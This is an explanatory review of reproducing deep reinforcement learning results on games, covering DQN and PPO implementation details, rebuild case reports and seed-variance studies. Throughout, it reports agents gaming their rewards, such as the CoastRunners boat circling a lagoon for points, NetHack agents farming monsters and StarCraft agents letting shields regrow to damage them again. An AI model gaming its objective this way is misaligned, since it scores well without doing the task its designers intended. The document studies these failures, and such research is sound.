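# Reproducing deep reinforcement learning results on games: how it is done, what unintended behaviour it reveals, and where it goes wrong

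## What it means to reproduce a game-playing result, and what counts as unintended behaviour

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Games have long been a main testing ground because they supply a score, run fast and can be restarted any number of times. Reproducing a result means obtaining a published finding again, by running the original code, writing the agent anew or testing it under other conditions. Most attempts compare scores, but some researchers also examine how the agent earned its score, because agents have repeatedly reached high scores in ways their designers did not intend.

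The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI blog post that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published in December 2016. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for progress around it. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would still reflect racing. Instead, the agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, drove the wrong way and never finished the race, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

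That post gives a second team little to work with, because Clark and Amodei named no learning algorithm, published no code for the agent, and gave neither per-run figures nor the number of human players behind the average. There seems to be no independent reproduction in the game itself. Web and preprint searches found none, although they could have missed a small or poorly indexed attempt. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, appears to list only one report of the case, OpenAI's own post.

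The software is also old. The experiment ran on OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform that connected agents to ordinary programs through a remote desktop. The agent received screen pixels and sent keystrokes in real time, with variable lag. For browser games written in Flash, a separate network read the score off the screen and passed it on as the reward. The *Universe* code page now directs users to a successor, *Gym Retro*, which OpenAI archived on 29 May 2026.

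Later writers have had only the first experiment to retell, and some details have changed in the retelling. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, presents CoastRunners as an Atari game from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that runs Atari 2600 games as test environments. The current ALE documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, does not list it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide learning, but in Clark and Amodei's account the points were the game's own score. Anyone trying to repeat the experiment from these retellings would look for the wrong game, or for a reward that nobody had added.

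### How the agents learn, and how researchers score them

Agent and game interact in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually the screen image, and chooses an action, such as a joystick direction. The game moves to a new state and returns a reward, usually the change in score. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, write this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a distribution over starting states. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with a discount on later ones:

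G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one; at γ = 0.9, it counts for almost nothing. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, so the designers' intentions affect it only if R expresses them. Leike and colleagues therefore give each of their test environments another function, R*, which measures what the designers want and which the agent never receives.

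DQN (deep Q-network), best known in the version DeepMind researchers published in 2015, uses a network that takes in recent screen images and outputs, for each action a in state s, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return if the agent takes a now and the best actions afterwards. Training adjusts the network to bring this estimate closer to a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To keep training stable, the program uses random samples of stored past steps and computes the target with an older copy of the network. The agent explores by acting at random, often at first and rarely later. The 2015 version also clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so gaining 10 points and gaining 500 points counted the same in training. An agent described as "trained on the score" may therefore have pursued something slightly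 different from the score.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, adjusts the action probabilities themselves. The agent plays a batch of steps, and the program works out for each action an advantage A: how much better things went afterwards than a learned estimate had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, the others less. Since one large change can ruin a policy, PPO takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of

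min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that had a probability of 10% and turned out well. Once its probability passes 12%, a further increase adds nothing to the objective, and the program has to collect new play before it can push the action further.

Much of the published work applies these methods to Atari games in the ALE. The agent receives a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, or in some set-ups the console's 128 bytes of memory, and chooses among at most 18 joystick and button combinations. Most experiments use frame skipping, in which the emulator (the program that imitates the console) repeats each chosen action for a fixed number of frames. The default in the current version is four, according to the Farama Foundation, so at 60 frames a second the agent decides 15 times a second. An older version, still widely used,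 skips no frames unless the researcher adds frame skipping. The two versions also differ in whether they use sticky actions, a setting that randomly repeats the previous action in place of the chosen one. Two experiments on the same game can therefore involve different tasks.

Scores in different games have different scales, and researchers commonly convert them to a human-normalized score:

100% × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random).

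If random play earns 200 points, the human reference 1,200 and the agent 1,700, the result is 1,500 ÷ 1,000, or 150%. This percentage depends heavily on the human reference. In the version of the tennis-like game Pong that OpenAI used to check Universe, frame skipping made the game run at four times its normal speed. On a scale from −21 to 21, the agent reached +17 and humans only −11. If random play loses every point and so scores −21, the agent's result is 38 ÷ 10, or 380%. Against a human who scored +9 at a comfortable speed, the same play would give about 127%. The 20% in the CoastRunners post compares average scores directly, and it can't be converted to this measure without a score for random play.

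### Rerun, rebuild and re-evaluation

A rerun uses the authors' released code and can confirm that it yields results like those in the paper on other machines and with other seeds (the numbers that start the random generators). It provides little evidence of whether the paper describes the code correctly, and any bugs in the code affect the rerun too. Running the same code also doesn't guarantee the same figures. Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss, of Leiden University, point out that an exact training curve is difficult to reproduce, so reviewers have to take published figures on trust. They propose that authors release the original experimental data. Results also depend on which runs are counted. Leike and colleagues trained each of their agents with 20 seeds and, as they openly stated, removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs because one of their two algorithms was unstable.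 Someone who reran the code faithfully but averaged all 20 runs would probably get lower numbers.

In a rebuild, researchers write a new implementation from the published description. If it succeeds, the finding does not hang on a quirk of one program, and the description contains what a reader needs. Failure is harder to interpret, since the original may be wrong, the description may be incomplete, or the new code may contain a mistake. *Reproducing the tree gridworld* illustrates how much can ride on a line of text. The author of *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) wanted to repeat an experiment in which an agent chops trees on a 10 × 10 grid, and learned from the original authors that they had released no code. The paper did give the rule for regrowth. With n trees standing out of a maximum of 10, a new tree appears with probability

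max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) ÷ log(11)).

With nine trees left the chance is about 29%, with one tree about 9%, and with none one in a million. An agent that clears the grid will therefore get almost no further reward, and a rebuild that mishandled the case n = 0 would remove that feature of the task without any obvious sign. The new version also draws the grid in the style of an existing family of video games, where the original used an array of ones and zeros, so the new agent would learn from different input.

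The same sensitivity would affect a rebuild of CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have circled forever if the track had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been placed slightly differently. A rebuilt race could therefore fail to reproduce the loop even with the original learning algorithm.

A re-evaluation tests an existing agent or algorithm under conditions that differ from those in the original paper, such as another frame-skip setting, an altered level or an unfamiliar opponent. It can show how far a finding extends, and it can distinguish between two explanations of an agent's behaviour that make the same predictions under the original conditions. It cannot verify the original score, because an agent that does badly in the new test may still have achieved that score in the original one.

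### Four explanations of a surprising behaviour

If an agent in a reproduction behaves oddly, one possible explanation is an exploit, a way of gaining reward through a flaw in the scoring rule, the game program or the emulator. The lagoon loop is one example. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites others from earlier work on the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which agents looped through a stretch of play that repeatedly gave a small reward. Dharna and colleagues report a similar pattern from a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the game's aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return. Designers can also introduce the flaw themselves. In a set of StarCraft II battles, they rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow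 back, and the agents let the shields recover in order to damage them again. In the Atari game Q*bert, the flaw appeared to be a bug in the program.

An agent may also learn the wrong thing from a sound reward. A shortcut is reliance on a cue that accompanies success in training but is not part of the intended task. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. The platform game CoinRun, for example, gives a reward only for reaching a coin. In ordinary training levels, an agent that goes right also gets the coin, so going right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way moved mainly right in 50 new environments. The scoring rule needs no correction here, because the ambiguity about the goal comes from the training levels.

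Some unintended behaviours are weaknesses that matter only when an opponent exploits them. Leike and colleagues built a small environment in which the agent must pick one of two boxes. In one room, the reward is placed at random. In another, a foe predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the other box. A fixed habit does no harm in the first room but is ruinous against the foe, where the agent has to randomize. Tests against chance, or against opponents that do not look for habits, will not reveal this weakness.

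Finally, the odd behaviour may be an artefact, meaning an apparent result that comes from a coding error, a test setting or chance. A few Atari games, including Breakout and Tennis, do not start until the player presses the fire button, and the player must press it again after each lost life. The Farama Foundation warns that until then the screen does not change, no reward arrives and the episode never ends. If an agent's training program pressed the button automatically but the test program does not, the agent may stand still indefinitely, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it has learned to avoid losing by not playing.

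Intended and unintended behaviour can earn the same score. Leike and colleagues showed this with a grid-world boat race modelled on CoastRunners. The track has eight cells around a central wall, and four of them carry arrows. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per move. A full lap takes eight moves and passes four arrows, for 12 − 8 = 4 points. An agent that moves back and forth between one arrow cell and the cell before it also earns 4 points in eight moves, because it enters the arrow cell four times. Over an episode of 100 moves, both agents collect about 50 points, but only the first completes any laps, about twelve. The two agents therefore have the same R, but the first has a higher R*, which counts net clockwise motion.

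*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on the visible reward in this boat race discovers the back-and-forth trick. The researchers needed ten well-behaved agents, so they trained them with PPO on the true return instead. Their observation supports the mechanism behind the CoastRunners story, but not its figures.

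A rebuilt agent that matches a published score may therefore have learned the same exploit as the original, a different one, or the intended way of playing. If both agents rely on the same shortcut, their scores will match as long as the cue it depends on is present. A weakness won't lower the score unless an opponent probes for it, and an error in shared test code can raise both scores equally. Krakovna and colleagues note that this hardly matters to researchers comparing learning algorithms, because the task is to maximize the given objective and a loophole is a legitimate way to do it. Benchmark scores are adequate for that comparison.

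If researchers know the highest score that normal play can reach, a score above it can't be explained by normal play alone. Either the agent found a loophole or the test program miscounted, which was a real possibility on a platform that read scores off the screen. Clark and Amodei wrote that the looping boat in CoastRunners scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally, but nobody has published that maximum score.

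## Rebuilding an agent from its paper: case reports

In 2017 and 2018, programmers on three rebuilding projects published accounts of the details missing from the original papers and the mistakes in their own code. Two projects rebuilt DQN, and the third rebuilt an agent that learns from human judgements instead of a game score.

### What the DQN paper left out

Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt DeepMind's 2015 agent at Brown University with different software libraries. They trained it on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Seaquest for 50 million steps each and tested it every 250,000 steps. Following DeepMind's procedure, they kept the network that did best in these 200 tests and had it play 30 games, with 5% random actions. The average scores, with the reported spread, were:

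| Game | Rebuild | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.7 (± 1.1) | 18.9 (± 1.3) |
| Breakout | 339.3 (± 86.1) | 401.2 (± 26.9) |
| Seaquest | 6,309 (± 1,027) | 5,286 (± 1,310) |

The rebuild scored about 15% lower in Breakout and 19% higher in Seaquest. Roderick and colleagues attribute the differences to their gradient method and learning rate, but they did not test this by running DeepMind's gradient method in their own program. They also seem to have trained only one agent per game, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the gaps.

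One poorly described detail, how to treat lost lives, had a clear effect on scores. Most Atari games give the player several lives. During training, DeepMind's researchers treated each lost life as the end of an episode, a choice they described in a single sentence. The DQN training target leaves out the value of the next state if the episode ends there. Suppose the agent loses a life but the game continues, the reward is zero, and the network values the next state at 10. If episodes end only when the game does, the target is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, where 0.99 is the discount factor. If they also end at each lost life, the target is 0, and the agent learns to strongly avoid losing lives.

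Roderick and colleagues trained agents with and without the life-loss rule. In Breakout, the agent with the rule improved much faster, but the agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, with more variation. In Seaquest, a more complex submarine game, the agent with the rule stayed well ahead throughout. The interface that connected their program to the ALE did not pass on the number of lives, so they had to modify it. A team that used the unmodified interface would have scored lower in Seaquest without seeing any error message.

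The gradient method caused a different problem. DeepMind's researchers cited RMSProp, a training method by Geoffrey Hinton that scales the change in each network weight by the recent size of its gradient. If g is the gradient for a weight w, and M a running average of g², Hinton's rule is

w ← w − αg ÷ √(M + ε),

where α is the learning rate and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. DeepMind's released code also kept a running average m of g itself and used

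w ← w − αg ÷ √(M − m² + ε).

Roderick and colleagues kept Hinton's rule, which their library supplied, and had to lower the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.00005. For the same ε, DeepMind's rule divides by a number no larger than Hinton's, so its steps are at least as big. From the formulas alone, Hinton's rule should if anything need a higher learning rate. A different ε may explain why they had to lower it, but they report no value for ε. Whatever the reason, a programmer who copied the published learning rate into a standard library would have trained with steps of the wrong size.

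Roderick and colleagues found several smaller details in DeepMind's code, so their rebuild did not rest on the paper alone. Each episode began with up to 30 idle frames, the agent played at random for 50,000 steps before learning started, and the program updated the network only at every fourth step. The length of training also needed interpretation. DeepMind's researchers gave it as 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play, but at 60 frames a second, 50 million frames last less than ten days. The two figures agree only if "frame" means a frame on which the agent chose an action, which happened once every four emulator frames. Roderick and colleagues' figure of 50 million steps fits that reading.

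They also warn that DQN can get worse as it trains. In Breakout, an agent that averages over 400 points may average only about 200 after much more training. One reason is that the network learns to estimate the values of actions, and more accurate estimates can produce worse choices. Suppose two actions have true values of 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. The agent correctly picks the second action. An update that changes the estimates to 2 and 1 halves the total squared error, from 8 to 4, but the agent now picks the wrong action. A programmer who sees the score collapse may therefore look for a bug that does not exist.

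### OpenAI Baselines and bugs that do not stop the program

OpenAI released Baselines, a collection of reference code for known algorithms, to prevent researchers from claiming progress over buggy or badly tuned versions of older methods. *OpenAI Baselines: DQN* (OpenAI, 2017), the post that accompanied the first release, reported that six of a sample of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms had subtle bugs, which a community member had found and the code's author had confirmed. Some were mild, such as ignoring the gradients on some training examples. The serious ones made the program report scores higher than the true result, so anyone who compared a correct agent with those scores would have looked for a fault in the correct agent.

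OpenAI's implementation of DQN did badly on Seaquest until the programmers looked at the images it received. To save computation, their program converted each colour screen to greyscale by taking a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values. They had set the weight for green wrongly, which made the fish disappear, presumably because they came out in the same shade as the water. The fish reappeared when the programmers corrected the colour values. OpenAI later added a function to Gym, its collection of test environments, that lets researchers see the same images as the agent.

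People can also mistake random play for learning. OpenAI published a video of an agent playing the Atari game H.E.R.O. at random, and warned that anyone who saw this early in training could easily believe the agent was learning. Checking that a trained agent outscores a random one guards against this mistake.

DeepMind's researchers also wrote that it helped to clip the error term to between −1 and 1, a sentence that was easy to misread. The error δ is the difference between the target and the network's estimate Q(s, a). Training reduces a loss computed from δ, usually ½δ², and the slope of this loss determines how much each training step changes the network. An error of 5 gives a loss of 12.5 and a slope of 5.

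One way to follow the sentence is to clip the error first and then compute the loss. Errors of 4 and 5 both become 1 and give a loss of ½, so the slope is zero and the network learns nothing from them. The other way is to clip the slope instead. This is equivalent to using the Huber loss, which is ½δ² for errors of up to 1 in size and |δ| − ½ for larger ones. An error of 5 then gives a loss of 4.5 and a slope of 1, a fifth of the slope without clipping, so the network still moves towards the target.

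| Loss | At error 4 | At error 5 | Slope at error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 8 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Error clipped to 1, then squared and halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Huber loss | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Errors of this size can occur even though DQN clips each reward to 1, because a value adds up many future rewards. With the first method, the agent doesn't learn from the steps it misjudged most. OpenAI found this mistake in one DQN implementation and identified the Huber loss as the correct interpretation. DeepMind's researchers had explained that the clipping corresponds to an absolute-value loss for large errors, but they described it as clipping "the squared error", which suggests the wrong method.

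Programmers continued to have trouble with this. In *Creating a Clipped Loss Function*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, people writing their own DQN found that clipping the loss stopped the gradient. One of them recommended limiting the gradient of each network weight to between −1 and 1, which differs from both clipping the loss and using the Huber loss. If raising a weight by one unit would raise Q by 0.1, an error of 5 under the squared loss gives that weight a gradient of size 0.5. A limit of 1 leaves this gradient unchanged, whereas the Huber loss reduces it to 0.1.

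Libraries now include the Huber loss. The documentation for Ray's RLlib library gives the formula above, with a default threshold of 1. But following the 2015 paper correctly doesn't guarantee the best agent. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) presents a different way of handling large errors and reports significantly better results than existing agents that clip them.

OpenAI's programmers adjusted the agent's settings only after debugging. They found that the share of random actions mattered a great deal, and settled on lowering it to 10% over the first million steps and to 1% over the next 24 million. They noted that if the code had still contained bugs, they would probably have chosen different settings to compensate for faults they had not yet diagnosed.

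### Eight months on learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that an agent can learn Atari games without access to the score. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's play and choose the better one. A second network learns a reward function that predicts these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the game.

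Matthew Rahtz (2018) rebuilt the system as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He expected it to take three months, which he considered a pessimistic estimate, but it took about eight. Cloud computing cost him about $850. He spent most of the time debugging, and getting the agent to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

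His first training runs failed, and it took him a couple of months to find out why. He had normalized the screen images (brought their pixel values to a standard scale) when training the agent, but had forgotten to do so when training the reward network. The program also normalized the predicted rewards incorrectly. The reward network still predicted preferences accurately, so the obvious check, measuring that accuracy, didn't reveal either error.

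The way the reward network compares clips shows how this can happen. It gives each clip a number, v₁ or v₂, and predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

e^v₁ ÷ (e^v₁ + e^v₂).

The probability is about 73% for the numbers 2 and 1, and the same for 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. The accuracy therefore stays the same when every number is 100 too high, but an agent that trains on these numbers receives a very different reward.

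Rahtz found the fault almost by accident. When he gave the network the difference between successive frames rather than the frames themselves, training in a simple environment went much better. He was tempted to keep the improvement and move on, but he could not see why it helped so much. Then he realized that subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which suggested a problem with normalization. Another time, he ignored a small, unexplained drop in the program's speed and so missed a bug in its parallel processing for several months.

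During a final clean-up, Rahtz found a mistake in his implementation of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The reward network uses two identical copies to process a pair of clips, one for each clip, but his program switched off different parts in each copy and so treated the clips differently. When he corrected this, training broke down completely, although the network predicted preferences as accurately as before. He does not explain why. The other settings may have come to depend on the mistake, or the extra randomness may have helped.

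Near the end, he could not get even his simplest task to work again, in which the agent moves a dot to the centre of a square. He ran three more copies of the job that had originally succeeded, and only one succeeded. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but if the true success rate were one in three, three runs of correct code would all fail about 30% of the time. The next section describes experiments that measure this variation between seeds more systematically.

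This made his usual way of debugging unworkable. In ordinary programming, he could change something and see the effect within minutes, so it made sense to test the first idea that came to mind. Training an agent on Pong took about ten hours, so testing guesses this way could take a week. He switched to listing all the possible causes, judging how well each fitted what he had seen, and starting a run only when he knew which result would distinguish between the most likely ones. Sometimes he thought for several days without running anything. He also kept a detailed log of his current aim, his hypotheses, the question each run was meant to answer, and the results. Before a run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he looked for the probable cause and fixed it first.

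Rahtz's finished program did less than the original. According to its code page, *learning from human preferences*, he trained agents on the moving dot and on Pong with preferences that the program generated from each task's own rewards. A person made the choices only in the racing game Enduro, where the agent had to stay alongside other cars. He left out several features of the original, including the use of several reward networks to select informative clips, so these tasks evidently do not require them. He also limited the length of Enduro games so that the weather would not change, because the original researchers had noted that changes in the background confused the agent. His rebuild therefore couldn't reproduce that failure. It also provides no strong evidence that the reward network generalizes because, as Rahtz points out, a person training the Enduro agent ends up judging nearly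 every possible car position, so the network may have memorized them.

### When a bug looks like behaviour

These programmers' bugs could easily have passed for unintended behaviour, though none of them set out to study it. A Seaquest agent that cannot see fish may steer into them, and an observer might conclude that it had learned to take risks for points. If a normalization error adds a constant to the reward at every step, an agent can earn more by prolonging the game, and it would appear to have learned to stall. If the error subtracts a constant, the agent can earn more by ending the game quickly, and it would appear to have learned to give up. In both cases the agent would be responding correctly to a reward that the programmer never meant to give.

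*A Tour of Gotchas When Implementing Deep Q Networks with Keras*, a programmer's guide based on another DQN rebuild, explains that older versions of Gym repeated each action for two to four frames. A programmer who followed the DQN paper and repeated every action four times would unknowingly let the agent act only once every 8 to 16 frames. Sticky actions were also on by default. The guide mentions the frustration of watching a Pong paddle ram the edge of the screen instead of hitting the ball. Nobody could tell from the screen alone whether the network had chosen that movement or the environment had repeated it.

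Tuning makes such faults harder to find. A programmer who adjusts the settings until the score matches the paper's may have compensated for a bug. Another team that uses the same settings with correct code may then fail, as Rahtz did when he repaired his dropout.

These reports can't show how often these problems happen. The writers chose to describe their own projects, and people who gave up after two months rarely publish an account. There is also no comparison group, because nobody gave the same paper to several teams, or to one team that tuned early and another that debugged first. OpenAI's figure of six out of ten comes from a small sample of popular programs, whose many users may have found bugs that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Rahtz suspects that hindsight influenced some of his advice. The cases do show that certain mistakes are possible and can stay hidden for months, which is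 enough reason to check for them.

### Reference implementations since then

Few researchers now need to write DQN or PPO from scratch. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) describes a small library, released by Google researchers in 2018, with four agents related to DQN, automatic tests that cover more than 98% of the code, and a single file that lists all the settings of an experiment. Castro and colleagues also trained each agent five times on 60 Atari games and published the trained networks and logs, so that others could compare their own results with these run by run.

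Dopamine's default DQN differs from the 2015 agent in using sticky actions and in ending an episode only when the game ends, not when a life is lost. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that ending episodes at each lost life raises scores in some simpler games, but they cite evidence that it lowers them in others, because the agent cannot learn the full consequences of losing a life. The library also includes the published settings, though a figure differs there too. Castro and colleagues' comparison table lists 1% random actions for DQN during testing, whereas DeepMind's researchers and Roderick and colleagues used 5%. At 15 decisions a second, that is about 9 random actions a minute instead of 45.

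By 2025, researchers could choose among several maintained libraries, and Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice matters. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* lists 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 whose authors assumed it does not. The team ran PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Half of the runs with Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines scored above a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou.

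The three better libraries still differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced part of these differences to the limit on the length of a game. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL ended games at 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while Baselines allowed more. In the shooting game Atlantis, the Baselines agent averaged about 2,088,000 points, against 881,000 and 946,000 for the other two. With the same limit it averaged 848,000, and the significant difference disappeared. It also disappeared in Double Dunk and Tennis, where the limit raised the Baselines scores. The libraries still differed in the other six games, and the two other code discrepancies the researchers examined did not explain why.

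Maintenance has also changed which code is used as the reference. Baselines contains the original PPO code, but Hundal and colleagues found no changes to it after 2020, whereas the other four libraries had received updates in 2024. They could not use the original DQN program because of installation problems, so they used Dopamine's version as their standard, which DQN's developers had endorsed as accurate. Rahtz's code requires Python 3.7 or earlier.

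Hundal and colleagues suspect that critical bugs caused the low scores of RLlib and Tianshou. But they searched for causes only among the three higher-scoring libraries, so the low scores may instead come from a mismatch between the common settings and how RLlib and Tianshou use them. Later releases may also have removed some of the differences.

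## Controlled experiments on seeds and code details

People who rebuild an agent often change several things at once, so they can seldom tell which change affected the score. Other researchers have held the algorithm fixed and varied one thing, such as the seed, the network size or the library.

### One algorithm, different seeds and code

Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). They used physics simulations, not games. In each simulation, the agent moves the joints of a simple robot, such as the two-legged HalfCheetah or the one-legged Hopper.

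To test the effect of the seed, they trained ten HalfCheetah agents that differed only in their seed. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far the policy can change in one update. They then split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two learning curves lay far apart, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

All ten runs used the same program and settings, so the difference between the sets was due to chance. A valid test would give such a low p-value for only about one in 600 random splits. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs. They also averaged the test over the whole learning curve, whose points are not independent. The experiment shows that two averages of five runs can differ greatly, but not how often they do.

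Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO from three codebases with the same settings. The figures are average returns over five runs, with standard errors:

| Code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 (± 140) | 2,674 (± 227) |
| rllab | 834 (± 317) | 1,303 (± 89) |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 (± 256) | 2,828 (± 70) |

Baselines did worst in HalfCheetah and best in Hopper, so a team that checked its code on Hopper alone would have found nothing wrong.

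The size of the network mattered just as much. PPO averaged 2,790 in Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much as the smaller one's, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. PPO's usual clipping limit is supposed to prevent such large changes, but evidently did not do so here.

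Henderson and colleagues found unintended behaviour in two tasks. In Swimmer, an agent controls a jointed figure in a fluid and can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. PPO agents averaged only 107, so a flailing agent could look like an improvement. Its learning curve rises like that of an agent learning to swim, and the researchers recognized the difference from video. In Hopper, agents trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) settled for staying upright until time ran out, which earned a survival bonus.

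*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2022 blog post by Shengyi Huang and other programmers, lists details of PPO that published descriptions often leave out. For example, the program rescales the advantages in a batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so advantages of 1, 2 and 3 become −1, 0 and 1. An action that turned out better than expected can then become less likely because others in the batch did better still.

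Hundal and colleagues, who compared PPO libraries in the study described in the previous section, found similar differences between DQN programs. Stable-Baselines3 starts to reduce the share of random actions immediately, whereas Dopamine waits. At the start of a game, when the agent has not yet seen enough frames to fill its input, one program duplicates frames and the other fills the gap with zeros. Hundal and colleagues also repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of DDPG, and two of the three outcomes they tested were reversed. This is only one study, but it shows that the choice of library can determine which method appears better.

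### One trained agent, different scores

A trained agent can also score very differently from one play of the same game to the next. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents with three algorithms from OpenAI Baselines on five Atari games. They used ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game, and had every trained agent play its game 100 times. They did not use sticky actions, so the variation presumably came from the agents' random choice of actions and from how each play began.

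In Breakout, the scores covered almost the entire range possible on the first level, with a mean of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated over all 1,000 games, the scores of single games had a standard deviation of about 100 points. The small standard error also assumes that the games were independent, although only ten agents played them.

In Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO) formed two clusters. The mean, 2,425, fell between the clusters, and scores near it were among the rarest. Individual agents had scores in both clusters. Agents trained with the other two algorithms did not show this pattern, so the game is probably not the cause. The clusters may reflect two ways of playing, or a difficult moment that an agent survives in only some games. Q\*bert also has a bug, described in a later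 section, but Clary and colleagues compared only scores, so it is unclear whether any agent used it.

Such variation makes it risky to pick the best agent by its highest score. Suppose agent A always scores 100, while agent B scores 0 or 180 with equal probability, averaging 90. If each plays ten games, B has a 99.9% chance of reaching 180 at least once, and a researcher who compares maximums will then choose B despite its lower average. Keeping the best network from 200 tests during training, as DeepMind's researchers did with DQN, carries a similar risk, because some of its lead over the other networks will be luck. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores. Playing extra games with a finished agent takes far less computation than training another one.

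### Where the randomness comes from, and what a fixed seed achieves

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a version of DQN in which they could switch each source of randomness on and off. They trained five agents on Breakout for each source and tested each agent on 100 games. The final scores were:

| What varied between the five runs | Mean score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
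|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Calculations on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Random actions during training | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Starting weights of the network | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Choice of stored steps to learn from | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |

The graphics processor causes variation because it can add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the order matter. If a program rounds to three significant digits after each addition, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when it adds from the left, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. After tens of thousands of steps, these errors lead the agent to choose a different action. It then sees different screens and learns from different data, so the runs drift further apart.

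Five runs per group are too few to rank the sources of variation reliably. Nagarajan and colleagues found that starting weights caused more variation than the graphics processor, but the difference was significant only at a lenient 10% level. The sticky-action group isn't directly comparable with the others, because its agents trained on a different version of the game with fewer random actions.

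With everything fixed, the five runs produced identical networks. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) reports the same result with PPO and a simulated quadrotor. Five runs with one seed had identical weights at every checkpoint, whereas the final returns of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean.

When a training run can be repeated exactly, a programmer who changes one line and gets a different result knows that the line had an effect. Researchers who find one odd agent among ten can also retrain it, saving it more often, to find out when the behaviour began. But setting a single seed is often not enough to make a run repeatable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives code that seeds all the random generators in a typical program and warns that even the deterministic mode of the PyTorch library may not cover every operation. Identical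 code can also give different results on another computer. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines with different graphics processors, operating systems and library versions, and got two different learning curves.

Repeating a run exactly does not show that a finding is general. Five identical runs contain no more information than one, and a different seed may still produce an agent that plays quite differently.

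Some randomness comes from timing, which no seed controls. Large experiments often divide the work between actors, which play the game, and a learner, which updates the network and sends the new version to the actors. In IMPALA, a widely used design of this type, the update can arrive while an actor is partway through a stretch of play. In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters by making the learner pause for one second after each update. The actors changed networks 12 or 13 times during a stretch of 240 steps without the pause, and once with it. The learning curves over ten seeds differed clearly, although all the listed settings were the same.

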